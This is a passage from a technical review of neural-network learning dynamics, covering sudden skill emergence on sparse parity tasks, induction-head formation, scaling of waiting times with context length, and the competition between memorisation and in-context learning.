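The first skill passes 90% well before the second reaches 10%, at about $t=24$, so the loss visibly falls in steps at first. From about the fourth skill on, the rises overlap. When the hundredth skill is half learned, about 30 skills are between 10% and 90%, and each accounts for only a few hundredths of a percent of the initial loss, so no single jump is visible in the total.

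The shape of the total follows from counting the skills that remain. By time $t$ the model has learned roughly the first $K$ skills, where $K$ is proportional to $t^{1/(1+\alpha)}$. The rest contribute

$$L(t)\approx\frac12\sum_{k>K}p_k\;\propto\;K^{-\alpha}\;\propto\;t^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}.$$

Using the full logistic curves instead of sharp steps changes only the constant multiplying the power law, because every curve is the same function of $p_kt$. For $\alpha=0.6$ the exponent is 0.375, so training ten times longer reduces the loss to about 42% of its earlier value. Nam and colleagues proved that the exponent is also $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ for the amount of data, and $\alpha$ for the number of skills the model has room for.

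Minniti and colleagues compared these predicted exponents with those of networks trained on parity tasks whose frequencies they controlled. The fitted exponents for network size were within 6% of the prediction. Those for the amount of data were off by 10% to 27%, and the result depended on which part of the curve they fitted.

A power law is only weak evidence about the mechanism, however. Nam and colleagues point out that replacing each product $a_kb_k$ with a single weight $w_k$ leaves the exponents unchanged. Each skill then follows $1-e^{-p_kt}$, without a plateau. Only the delay before each skill rises depends on the weights multiplying each other, so testing the mechanism requires measuring individual skills.

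### Five skills in a trained network

Nam and colleagues made this test with a two-layer network that had 1,000 hidden units and learned five parity tasks, with $\alpha=0.6$. Their model starts with functions that already compute each parity. The network has to find the right three bits out of 32, which can be chosen in 4,960 ways. To allow for this, they added one constant for each resource, fitted it to a network that learned a single skill, and used it unchanged for all five:

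| What varies | Fitted constant | Prediction for five skills | Result in the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | Learning is 22 times slower than with ready-made skills | The fifth skill rises 13 times later than the first | Skills appeared at about the predicted times but took longer to finish |
| Data | 800 examples per skill | The first skill needs about 1,350 training examples in all, the fifth about 17,700 | The scale was right, but the rise was more abrupt |
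| Hidden units | 4 per skill | 20 units are enough for all five skills | The average was roughly right, with large differences between runs |

The model by Nam and colleagues has one fitted constant for each resource, three in all, although they describe it as having a "single fit parameter". The curves for five skills were still real predictions, because the constants came from a simpler network and the frequencies were known.

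The finish is slow because several hidden units contribute to each parity. Each unit follows a roughly logistic curve at its own speed, so the slowest ones produce a long tail. With little data, the model predicts partial learning. Its skill strength after training on $d$ examples of a skill is $1-\sqrt{1-d/800}$, or 0.29 for 400 examples. Real networks learned less than this from a few examples, then improved more sharply as examples were added. Nam and colleagues suspect that a network treats a few examples of a rare skill as noise in the common ones.

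The effect of network size was the hardest to predict. According to the model, ten hidden units are enough for two skills and half of a third, so the strength of the third should be 0.5. In nine of ten runs it was between 0.52 and 0.92. In the remaining run, the network learned the fourth skill instead of the third, and in one of the other nine it failed to learn the second.

A small transformer gave further support for the timing. With $\alpha=0.9$, its skills appeared at times proportional to $k^{1.9}$, as the model predicts.

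The constant of 22 represents the whole process of discovering a skill and is not derived from any theory. The model also assumes that skills never overlap, which is true here only because each input has one flag. In their later position paper, Nam and colleagues argue that real networks can behave as if their skills were separate, because they finish learning one skill before making much progress on the next. This is plausible for the five skills they tested, but less convincing for the hundredth skill, which rises together with about 30 others in the example above.

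### Skills that compete for the same weights

If skills were fully independent, a task ten times rarer should take ten times longer to learn. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Adam to train a network on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other, and the rare task took only about twice as long to learn. Progress on the rare task sped up sharply just as the network finished learning the common one. They called this one-after-another learning the Domino effect and proposed three models of it, each simpler than the last.

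The Geometry model gives each skill $i$ a direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ in the space of weights. The skill strength is how far training has moved the weights in that direction, and the loss is a weighted sum over skills:

$$R_i=(\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\mathbf{v}_i, \qquad L=\sum_i p_i\,(1-R_i)^2.$$

If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, gradient flow gives $dR_i/dt=2p_i(1-R_i)$, so every skill improves from the start and there is no Domino effect. The effect appears with sign gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. The gradient of a common skill is larger at almost every weight, so it determines almost every sign, and the rare skill makes little progress until the common one is learned. In simulations with two skills, the rare one took about twice as long to learn as the common one, however rare it was. Under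 ordinary gradient descent, its learning time grew in proportion to $1/p_2$, and the results with Adam were between these two.

The training rule causes the delay here, and no weights multiply each other. A late, sudden rise in a skill therefore does not by itself show that a saddle caused it.

The Resource model drops the directions and treats the weights as a resource that skills compete for. If $u_i=1-R_i$ is the part of skill $i$ still to be learned, then

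$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{p_iu_i}{\sum_j p_ju_j+N_0}.$$

Each skill gets a share of the progress in proportion to the size of its gradient, $p_iu_i$. The constant $\eta$ sets the overall speed, and $N_0$ represents wasted effort, for instance from noise. Dividing the equations for two skills shows that, at any given time, $u_i^{1/p_i}$ is the same for every skill. With frequencies of 1 and 0.01, the rare skill is only 4.5% learned when the common one is 99% learned. If $N_0=0$ and $\eta=1$, the common skill reaches 99% at time 1.03 and the rare one at 1.99, so the rare skill takes about twice as long.

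Liu and colleagues chose $N_0$ to make the Resource model match simulations of the Geometry model. The same value still worked after they changed the number of skills or their frequencies. This shows that the simpler Resource model is a good summary of the more detailed Geometry model, but the agreement isn't evidence about trained networks.

The Domino model is the limit with no waste and very unequal frequencies. Skill $n$ rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 between times $(n-1)t_0$ and $nt_0$, where $t_0=1/\eta$:

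$$R_n(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t\le (n-1)t_0\\ t/t_0-(n-1) & (n-1)t_0<t\le nt_0\\ 1 & t>nt_0.\end{cases}$$

The hundredth skill is then finished after 100 times as much training as the first, compared with about 1,585 times as much in the logistic model with $\alpha=0.6$. The loss also falls faster, as a power law in training time with exponent $\alpha$ instead of $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on multitask sparse parity with several settings of Adam, the best settings gave exponents between the two predictions. Nam and colleagues tested timing using ordinary gradient descent (with momentum for the transformer), so their results don't show that learning time is proportional to $1/p_k$ under Adam.

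When there are more skills than weights, the skills' directions can't all be perpendicular, and progress on one skill can undo progress on another. Liu and colleagues simulated this case with 1,000 skills, where the frequency of the $k$th skill was proportional to $1/k$. The loss fell as a power of the number of weights, with an exponent of about 0.34, the same as in a well-known fit to language models. This match is weak evidence for the model, because other frequencies give other exponents.

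The three models led Liu and colleagues to try several changes to training:

| Change | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sign gradient descent instead of Adam | Addition modulo 59, 10,000 steps, no weight decay | About 90% test accuracy, against about 0% with Adam |
| Extra weight on text the model predicts badly | GPT-2 small, a language model, trained for 10,000 steps | Lower validation loss, with the largest gain when the extra weight lasted 2,000 steps |
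| A separate half of the network for each skill | Squaring two numbers, one of them zero 99% of the time, 100 random starts | Both skills usually took about equally long, whereas in an undivided network the rare one took at least about twice as long |

The gain is largest on modular addition, but the models can't explain it because they describe only the training data, not generalisation. Liu and colleagues suspect that Adam has a long memory of past gradients, which makes its later steps too small. For the language model, they show the gain only as a curve. Extending the extra weight much further reduced the benefit or slowed training, possibly because some text is unpredictable noise.

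The divided network is the closest test of the Domino model. Splitting the weights among $n$ skills makes each skill $\sqrt n$ times slower to learn, but the network learns them all at the same time, so the total time should be proportional to $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$. This method requires knowing in advance which skills a task contains, and nobody knows this for language.

### Skills that build on each other

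Another main limitation of multitask sparse parity, according to *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), is that its tasks are independent. Liu and colleagues trained a network on three equally frequent parity tasks: one on bits 1 and 2, one on bits 3 and 4, and one on all four bits. The third parity follows from the other two, and the network started to learn it just as it mastered them. When the third task used four unrelated bits, the network learned it much later. The network must therefore have used the first two tasks to learn the original third one.

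The Resource model can reproduce this if a factor close to zero holds back the third skill until the other two have started. For the unrelated task, however, Liu and colleagues had to set the skill's effective frequency to 0.0045 and raise it to 0.08 after 2,000 steps. The model needed so much adjustment that it describes the curve rather than predicting it.

Minniti and colleagues found a case in which the height of a plateau can be calculated from the task alone. Each of their 32 tasks combined a private parity with one that all the tasks shared, and the answer was 0 only if both were 1. A network that has learned neither parity has a loss of at least 0.81 bits. Once it has learned the private one, that parity determines the answer half the time and leaves two equally likely answers otherwise, so the loss should be exactly 0.5 bits. The loss on the task they highlight did plateau near 0.5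 bits, then collapsed when the network learned the shared parity.

They also showed that the order in which networks learn tasks depends on how often each task appears. When a composite task appeared only 1.1 times as often as the simpler task it contained, networks learned the simpler one first. They usually learned the composite task first when it appeared five times as often, apparently by a direct route. Minniti and colleagues therefore estimate the time to learn a skill as its difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by its frequency.

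In language models, the loss on most tokens doesn't seem to fall in a single jump. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models, an openly available family of different sizes, on about ten million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it improved at several. They suggest that predicting most tokens takes several quanta. This may be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because it can then explain both a sharp curve, as one quantum, and a smooth curve, as many. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the hypothesis to derive a formula for how the benefit of a larger model depends on the amount of unique text.

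### Jumps that come from scoring or chance

All these models are based on the assumption that abilities really do appear suddenly. Nam and colleagues cite a critique by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who argue that the sharpness of a jump may depend on how performance is measured. Steady improvement on single tokens can look like a sudden new ability if an answer counts as correct only when every token is right. On ten-token answers, a language model that gets each token right independently with probability 0.5 scores 0.1%. At 0.8 it scores 11%, and at 0.95 it scores 60%.

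This objection doesn't apply to multitask sparse parity. The loss on each task and the skill strength are continuous measures with no pass/fail threshold, yet both stay flat before they change. The power-law sum also predicts that the average should look smooth even when performance on individual tasks does not.

Chance can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly, because two networks of the same size can end up with different abilities if they start from different random weights. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that on some tasks the distribution of performance across random starts has two peaks, one for networks that succeed and one for those that fail. The share that succeeds changes gradually as networks grow. If it rises from 30% at one size to 60% at the next, average performance improves smoothly, but someone who trains one network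 of each size may see a jump from failure to success. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern with continuous measures of loss, so switching to a continuous metric doesn't remove it.

Their result mainly concerns how the ability varies with model size, and leaves open whether each network learns it suddenly during training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied both questions in Pythia models of five sizes, with ten random starts for each size. Networks of the same size learned to continue a repeated sequence at very different times, and some small ones never did. All ten networks learned it at each of the two largest sizes. Within a single run, the probability of the right token stayed very small and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints.

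A probability is continuous, but it can still exaggerate a jump. A language model computes it from scores, and when the right token's score rises steadily relative to the others, its probability follows an S-shaped curve. Baherwani and colleagues found stronger evidence that the model itself changed. They inserted attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, and doing this for up to 16 attention heads recovered most of the ability. A scoring rule could not have produced that result, so the heads must have changed in a way that matters for the task.

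They then trained a one-layer transformer on a task in which each of 16 output bits is the parity of three input bits. The loss on each output bit had its own sudden drop, and in the case they examined most closely, two attention heads focused on the right inputs at the same moment. When they pushed attention towards the right inputs from the start, the network learned smoothly and almost at once, as a product of factors predicts when one factor is already in place.

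In the same experiment, the network learned the 16 output bits at different times, in an order that changed with the random start, even though all the bits were equally frequent and equally complex. In the logistic model, equally frequent skills can differ only in their starting strength, which has a small effect on timing. In the example above, a skill that starts ten times weaker rises only 25% later. Chance may therefore affect how long a network takes to find the relevant inputs, a process that Nam and colleagues replace with a constant.

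Averaging over many runs can make even this kind of learning predictable. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an accurate extrapolation of the average learning curve of more than 100 networks on a single sparse parity task, although these networks show no visible progress for the first few hundred steps. But a forecast of the average does not predict when any one network will learn the task.

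## Why does in-context learning switch on abruptly?

An induction head needs attention to focus in two layers, and neither layer helps the network much until the other works. Its formation may plausibly show the delay that arises when several factors multiply each other. Several small models describe how these factors grow. They mostly have the same order of events, but differ in what determines the length of the delay.

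### The steps that have to work together

Take the sequence A 0 B 1 A, where A and B are items and 0 and 1 are their labels. The network should answer 0. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, divide the computation into five steps:

1. In the first layer, the token 0 attends to the token before it, which is A.
2. The first layer adds a record of that A to the token 0.
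3. The head in the second layer reads each kind of information from the right place. It takes what it is looking for from the final A, what it compares this with from the records, and what it will copy from the labels.
4. It finds that the record attached to 0 matches the final A, and attends to 0.
5. It copies 0 to the output.

A network that lacks some of these steps can still do better than chance by guessing among the labels that appear in the sequence. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, each sequence contained two of the five possible labels, so this strategy raised accuracy from 20% to 50%. The loss then plateaued until the induction head formed, after which accuracy rose to 99.99%.

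### Three strengths, one inside another

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, found the same two phases in a network with two attention layers followed by a three-layer classifier. Each sequence had eight labelled items and a ninth to label, with 32 possible labels. Accuracy on unfamiliar items rose slowly from about 1 in 32 to 1 in 8 while the network learned to pick one of the labels in the sequence, then jumped. At the jump, the first layer began attending to the previous token and the second began attending to the correct label.

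Reddy then replaced the attention layers with formulas that contain only two trainable numbers. One sets how strongly each token attends to its predecessor, and the other sets how strongly the last item attends to a matching record. The classifier kept all its weights, so the whole model has far more than two parameters. Reddy trained it the same way as the full network and did not fit it to the full network's curves.

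This model also learned abruptly, and it reproduced the direction and general shape of the training data's effects on the full network's strategy. In both models, in-context learning became stronger and memory weaker when there were more classes of items, when the class in question appeared more often in each sequence, or when items of the same class varied more. In-context learning and memory both did well when a class's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, as word frequencies roughly are in language. An induction head and a classifier are therefore enough to produce these effects, but the model has the induction head's wiring built in and only has to learn how strongly to use it.

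To explain the jump itself, Reddy wrote down a loss with three variables. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of attention to the previous token, $\beta$ the strength of matching and $\gamma$ the strength with which the classifier turns a copied label into an answer. With $N$ pairs in the sequence and $M$ possible labels, the loss is

$$L=\log\left(1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(M-N)e^{-z'}\right),$$

$$z=\frac{e^y-1}{e^y+2N}\,\gamma, \qquad z'=\frac{e^y}{e^y+2N}\,\gamma, \qquad y=\beta\,\frac{e^\alpha}{e^\alpha+N}.$$

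Here $y$ is the attention score of the correct label, $z$ is the correct answer's lead over the other labels in the sequence, and $z'$ is its lead over labels that are not in the sequence. The three strengths are nested, because $\alpha$ affects the loss only through $y$, and $y$ affects it only through the terms that contain $\gamma$. Reddy calls them nested logits, where a logit is a score before the network converts it into a share or a probability.

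If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are still zero, the loss simplifies to

$$L=\log\left(N+(M-N)e^{-\gamma/(2N+1)}\right).$$

So $\gamma$ can grow on its own, and as it does the loss falls from $\log M$ to $\log N$ (from 3.47 to 2.08 with 32 labels and eight pairs). In this slow phase, the network learns to guess among the labels in its context. The loss has zero slope with respect to $\beta$ until $\gamma$ has grown, and with respect to $\alpha$ until $\beta$ has grown. The chain is shorter in Nguyen and Reddy's two-variable model, which describes a one-layer network. Gradient descent from zero produces a slow decline followed by a sudden drop, without any fitted constants. However, Reddy chose the form of the loss to capture a jump already seen in the full network, so the shape of the curve is not a prediction.

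The loss makes one prediction that Reddy could test, which is that training can fail when the number of labels $M$ equals the number of pairs $N$. At the starting point, the slope with respect to $\gamma$ has size $(M-N)/(M(2N+1))$, which is 0.044 in the example. It vanishes when $M=N$, because guessing among the labels in the sequence is then no better than guessing among all of them. The starting point becomes a saddle, from which one path leads to in-context learning and another to a poor solution. Reddy had already seen this behaviour in the small attention model, where only two of six runs learned the task in context with eight labels and eight pairs. The full network matched the prediction, learning in context reliably when there were more labels than pairs but not when the numbers were equal. This supports the idea that an easy first step helps the induction head form, although the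 prediction concerns whether the network succeeds and not how long it takes.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

Holding one factor of a product at a useful value shortens or removes the plateau, so supplying parts of an induction head ready-made should do the same. Singh and colleagues illustrated this with a loss on the product of three vectors:

$$L=\frac12\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^*b_j^*c_k^*-a_ib_jc_k\right)^2,$$

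where the stars mark the target values. This loss behaves like the three-weight product. Singh and colleagues chose three vectors after they had found three interacting parts in a trained network, so the number three is not a prediction of the model.

They tested the reasoning on a small transformer by clamping parts of its computation throughout training. They clamped the network's activity instead of its weights, because each network stores its records in directions that depend on its random start. When they gave a new network the first layer of a trained one, it learned much faster if both had begun from the same random weights than if they had not. The main experiments concern a single induction head:

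| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar to the unclamped curve |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
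| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

This is much stronger evidence for a product of factors than a similar loss curve would be, because the researchers changed the factors and the plateau responded as the product model implies. Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact: the first layer, matching and copying. Earlier work tended to treat copying as easy and focus on the other two. The evidence for exactly three parts is less complete, because none of these runs left the first layer to learn by itself. Clamping the first layer also made the task somewhat easier than usual, because it kept the records separate from the tokens that carry them.

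In another set of runs, the researchers fixed how one induction head split its attention between the two labels and let the other heads learn freely. When the fixed head attended only to the correct label, the loss fell smoothly. When the split was closer to even, the usual plateau returned, because the network had to rely on its other heads. When the fixed head attended only to the wrong label, learning was smooth again, because the network learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. Similarly, in the two-weight model, a fixed factor of −1 is as useful as a factor of 1.

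The clamps also show how observing only normal training can mislead researchers. Singh and colleagues gave snapshots from an ordinary run a perfect match and measured how well each one copied. Copying seemed to emerge in a jump, although it improves smoothly when the match is in place from the start of training. In a product, every factor appears to jump if the others delay its learning. So when several attention patterns appear together, as in Reddy's network, we cannot tell from their timing which one caused the delay.

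Clamping also showed that adding classes of characters slowed only the learning of matching, while adding labels slowed only the learning of copying. Either change delayed the jump in the full network. The effect of labels does not fit Reddy's loss, in which more labels make $\gamma$ grow faster from the start. This is probably because Reddy's loss has one copying strength for all labels, whereas a real network has to learn each label separately and sees each one less often when there are more of them.

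A single product also simplifies this network, because all eight heads in its second layer behaved to some degree like induction heads. The strongest one solved 98% of the training sequences by itself, and the other seven together did equally well. Training with only one head still worked, but the jump came later.

### Why longer contexts take longer

Muşat and colleagues derived a formula for the wait in terms of sequence length, which neither of these models gives. They derived it from a simplified transformer whose weights stay in a nineteen-dimensional space because the data look the same after any rotation. The proof uses this symmetry to show that each block of the average gradient must stay the same when rotated. For blocks that link items or labels, only multiples of the identity matrix meet this condition. Positions allow one extra pattern, which links each label to its item.

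The three dimensions that grow large have the same roles as Reddy's $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. To obtain equations for them, Muşat and colleagues held the other sixteen at zero. They also assumed that all the vectors for items, labels and positions are perpendicular and have length 1, and that the question always concerns the last of the $N$ pairs. Let

$$q=\frac{e^\alpha}{e^\alpha+2N-2}, \qquad s=e^{\beta q}, \qquad r=s+2N-1.$$

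In the first layer, the correct label gives a share $q$ of its attention to its own item. In the second, the final item gives the correct label $s$ times as much attention as any other token. Gradient flow on the squared error is then

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt}=\frac{2s}{r}-\frac{2\gamma(s^2+2N-1)}{r^2}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=qG, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt}=\beta q(1-q)G,$$

$$G=\frac{2(2N-1)\,\gamma s\,\bigl(r-\gamma(s-1)\bigr)}{r^3}.$$

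All three strengths start at zero, so attention is spread evenly at first and $d\gamma/dt=(1-\gamma)/N$. The network learns to output the average of everything in the context, which includes the right label. This takes time proportional to $N$ and lowers the loss only from 1 to $1-1/(2N)$. Matching can then improve, because even an untrained first layer passes on a faint record of each label's item. Attention to the previous token improves last, because it doesn't help until the second layer uses these records.

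Muşat and colleagues proved that the strengths pass ½ in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$. The first takes a time proportional to $N$ and the other two a time proportional to $N^2$. For long contexts, the equations for the second stage become simple enough to solve. With $\gamma$ close to 1,

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{e^\alpha}{2N^2}, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx\frac{\beta e^\alpha}{2N^2}.$$

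Dividing one by the other gives $\alpha=\beta^2/2$. It follows that $\beta$ passes ½ at about $t=N^2$ and $\alpha$ at about $1.7N^2$, and that both shoot up at about

$$t=\sqrt{2\pi}\,N^2\approx2.5N^2.$$

Each strength speeds up the other, and because attention depends exponentially on $\alpha$, both grow faster than exponentially towards the end. The wait grows as $N^2$ because the untrained first layer dilutes the record among about $2N$ tokens, and the untrained second layer dilutes the label by about the same factor. Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the wait four times as long.

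Muşat and colleagues count in-context learning as present once all three strengths exceed ½. In long contexts, this criterion is met too early. With 32 pairs, the final item at that point still gives the correct label only 1.6% of its attention, almost exactly what the label would get if attention were spread evenly. The loss doesn't drop until about $2.5N^2$, so the quadratic law also holds for the drop, but with a larger constant.

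The equations contain no fitted constants. Leaving out the other sixteen numbers made little difference with 8, 16 or 32 pairs, except that the induction head formed slightly sooner. Muşat and colleagues tested the quadratic law in separate simulations that kept the other sixteen numbers at zero, used perpendicular inputs and always queried the last pair. They also lowered the threshold for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from ½ to 0.1 to make the order easier to see. The measured times followed the predicted curve. This confirms the mathematics, but it doesn't show that a network with all its weights free obeys the same law, because the simulations share nearly all the assumptions of the proof.

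In a model that is a simple product of weights, the delay before learning takes off depends on how small the starting weights are. Here the delay depends on the length of the context. The network can move away from zero weights without a random push, because an attention head that attends equally to every token still passes on a little information from each one.

This depends on softmax, the step that converts attention scores into shares. Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, removed softmax from a one-layer transformer that learns to infer a linear rule from examples. They assumed that the rules, the inputs and the weights all share the same set of directions. Each direction then has its own pair of weights, whose product $a$ follows the logistic equation

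$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=2a\left(1-\frac{a}{a_\infty}\right),$$

where $a_\infty$ is the final value and $\tau$ is inversely proportional to the square of the input variance in that direction. A direction with twice the variance is learned about four times as fast, and the wait again depends on the logarithm of the starting value. The predicted weights and losses closely matched simulations of this model without fitted constants. What Mainali and Teixeira carried over to nonlinear transformers was a pair of measurements: how many directions dominate a weight matrix, and how close those directions are to their final ones. In attention-only transformers with two to four layers, the number of dominant directions dipped around the time in-context learning appeared, while a one-layer model that failed to learn in context showed no such dip. In a network that grokked modular arithmetic, the directions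 settled late, as the test loss fell. These are qualitative similarities. The theory did not forecast when either event would happen, and the second measurement requires knowing the final weights.

### Finding one relevant token among many

The quadratic law combines two searches, one in each layer. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied a single search. Sparse attention is attention that concentrates on a few tokens. Each input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors of length $d$, and the correct output is a fixed matrix times the last vector. The model has a weight matrix and one adjustable attention score for each position, so it has to learn both to attend to the last position and to apply the right matrix.

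If attention starts out even and the weight matrix starts at zero, two variables describe training. One is $w$, the matrix's progress towards its target. The other is $g$, the amount by which the last position's score exceeds the others. Attention to the last position is

$$A=\frac{1}{1+(T-1)e^{-g}},$$

and gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{A(\sqrt d-Aw)}{d}-\frac{(1-A)^2w}{d(T-1)},$$

$$\frac{dg}{dt}=A(1-A)\left[\frac{w(\sqrt d-Aw)}{d}+\frac{(1-A)w^2}{d(T-1)}\right].$$

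The terms with $T-1$ in the denominator come from the irrelevant tokens. At the start $w=0$, so nothing pushes attention in any direction until the matrix has learned something. The matrix learns slowly at first because only $1/T$ of its input is relevant. As it improves, attention starts to shift, which gives the matrix a cleaner signal, and each then speeds up the other's learning.

Zucchet and colleagues estimated the wait by approximating the equations with linear ones near the start. This gives a time of about $\tfrac12\sqrt d\,T\,\ln(2\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T)$ for the loss to fall by a fraction $\varepsilon$. The linear version makes attention grow too slowly, however, because $A$ depends exponentially on $g$. While $A$ is small and $d$ is large, a better approximation is

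$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx\frac{e^g}{\sqrt d\,T}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt}\approx\frac{we^g}{\sqrt d\,T}.$$

These are the equations for $\beta$ and $\alpha$ in the induction-head model, with $\sqrt d\,T$ in place of $2N^2$. The jump therefore comes at about $1.25\sqrt d\,T$, without a logarithm.

Simulations of the toy model agree with the predicted exponents of 1 and ½. For a relevant token that appears once, Zucchet and colleagues fitted the waiting time with $1.51\,T^{0.99}d^{0.49}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is their dimension. With 4,096 tokens of dimension 64, the fitted law gives about 44,000 and the approximation without a logarithm gives about 41,000. The linear estimate gives 178,000 for the 80% drop in loss that they used as their threshold.

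They do not carry over to transformers trained on versions of the same task:

| Model | Exponent for sequence length | Exponent for dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 1 | 0.5 |
| Simulated toy model | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| One-layer transformer, gradient descent on random samples | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| One-layer transformer, Adam | 0.57 | 1.31 |
| Two-layer transformer, Adam | 0.80 | 1.29 |

All the exponents for transformers were fitted to data. Longer sequences and larger dimensions delayed the jump every time, as the theory predicts, but dimension mattered far more than predicted, and the effect of length depended on the optimiser and the details of the task. When the relevant token was always in the same place, the exponent for length fell to about 0.3. A transformer has to process content that the toy model ignores, so Zucchet and colleagues can claim only that the theory gets the direction of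 the effects right, and they describe the match as qualitative.

### Why repetition helps

The toy model also explains why less varied data can make an ability appear sooner. If the relevant token appears $B$ times in each sequence, even an untrained attention head gives it $B$ times as much weight. The wait is then proportional to $\sqrt d\,T/B$, and the simulations followed this closely. The two-layer transformer also learned sooner as $B$ increased, though the fitted exponent for $B$ was −0.80 instead of −1.

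Repetition across sequences works less directly. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the training sequences have the same vector in the relevant position. The matrix soon learns how to handle that one vector. This gives attention a reason to shift to the right position, and the rest of the matrix then learns faster too. The predicted wait is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}}.$$

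With 64 dimensions, repeating one vector in a tenth of the sequences shortens the wait by a factor of 1.2, and repeating it in half of them shortens it by a factor of 4. In simulations of the toy model, the wait grew as this expression to the power of 1.02. The speed-up also appeared on test data without repetition, though heavy repetition slowed the later stages of learning. In transformers, repetition across sequences also made the jump happen earlier, but no power law described the times accurately.

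Zucchet and colleagues then turned to associative recall, a task that requires an induction head. The network sees $N$ pairs of tokens followed by the first token of one pair, and has to supply the second. They trained transformers with Adam and measured how long it took to reach 5% accuracy. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, the time followed

$$0.55\,V^{0.79}N^{2.25}.$$

Doubling the number of pairs therefore made the wait almost five times as long. The toy model has only one search and predicts a much weaker effect of length. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent is so high because the network has to learn two attention patterns together, and each raises the exponent. They proposed this after seeing the result, but the equations of Muşat and colleagues support it, since they contain two such patterns and give an exponent of 2.

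It is less clear how much the closeness of 2.25 to 2 means. The quadratic law assumes gradient flow, and on the simpler task Adam brought the exponent for length well below its theoretical value. If each of two searches contributed between 0.57 and 0.80, as in the transformers above, the total would be between about 1.1 and 1.6. That is below 2.25, so something else must also be making long sequences harder, perhaps the need to match tokens by content, which the single-search task leaves out.

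The two attention patterns appeared at the same time in these networks, as the three-variable model predicts when attention itself is measured. Matching strength provably passes ½ before the strength of attention to the previous token does, but both are still too weak at that stage to concentrate attention, and in the equations they rise sharply together.

Repetition also sped up associative recall, by a factor of about four when the relevant pair recurred within a sequence and about two when certain questions recurred across sequences. The researchers measured both gains on data without repetition. Too much repetition encouraged shortcuts, such as answering with the most frequent value in the sequence. Networks that learned these shortcuts did poorly on the test data for a long time, and some began to improve only late in training, which resembles grokking. The equations do not cover this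 behavior, because they describe how quickly a network fits its training data, not which of several solutions it finds.

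## What decides whether a network memorises or learns in context?

The models of the induction head describe how quickly in-context learning develops, but they leave out memorisation. A network trained on a limited number of items with fixed labels can either memorise the labels or learn in context. Networks tend to memorise when the data contain few distinct items or tasks and to learn in context when there are many, and the change between the two is sharp. Nguyen and Reddy proposed that a network learns in context when it can do so before it has memorised the data, rather than when the data contain more items than it has the capacity to memorise.

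### A race between memory and attention

Nguyen and Reddy created $K$ items, each a random vector of 63 numbers, and gave each one a fixed label, 1 or −1. A training sequence shows $N$ labelled items, usually 100, and then repeats one of them without its label. Each labelled item and its label share a single token, so one layer of attention is enough to find the matching item and copy its label. Their transformer has one attention layer and then a three-layer feedforward network, which processes the result without looking at other positions. It memorised the labels when $K$ was far below 10,000 and learned in context when $K$ was far above that.

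Their simplified model assumes that the feedforward part memorises, that attention learns in context and that their scores for the label add up. It also reduces attention to two strengths: $b$ sets how strongly it favours the matching item, and $w$ sets how much the copied label counts. If $x$ is the item in question, the score is

$$z=\phi(x)+w\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_j\ell_j, \qquad a_j=\frac{e^{b\,x_j\cdot x}}{\sum_k e^{b\,x_k\cdot x}},$$

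where $\phi(x)$ comes from the memorising part and $\ell_j$ is the label of example $j$. Random vectors with many entries are almost perpendicular, so the matching item gets a share of about $e^b/(e^b+N-1)$ of the attention and every other item gets $1/(e^b+N-1)$.

The network turns $z$ into a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right label. Early in training, attention adds very little to the score, and the average loss is approximately

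$$L\approx L_{\text{mem}}-\frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^bw-\frac{c_2w^2}{2}\right).$$

Here $L_{\text{mem}}$ is the loss of the memorising part by itself. If that part gives the wrong label of an item a probability $p$, then $c_1$ is the average of $p$ over all items, and $c_2$ is 1 minus the average of $p^2$ divided by $c_1$. Both start at ½. As the network memorises, $c_1$ falls towards 0 and $c_2$ rises towards 1. Gradient flow gives

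$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^b-c_2w\right), \qquad \frac{db}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\,we^b.$$

Even with $b=0$, $w$ starts to grow. The queried item is one of the $N$ examples, so its label is slightly more likely to be the more common one in the sequence, and evenly spread attention is enough to detect this. Once $w$ is positive, $b$ grows too, and each speeds up the other's growth.

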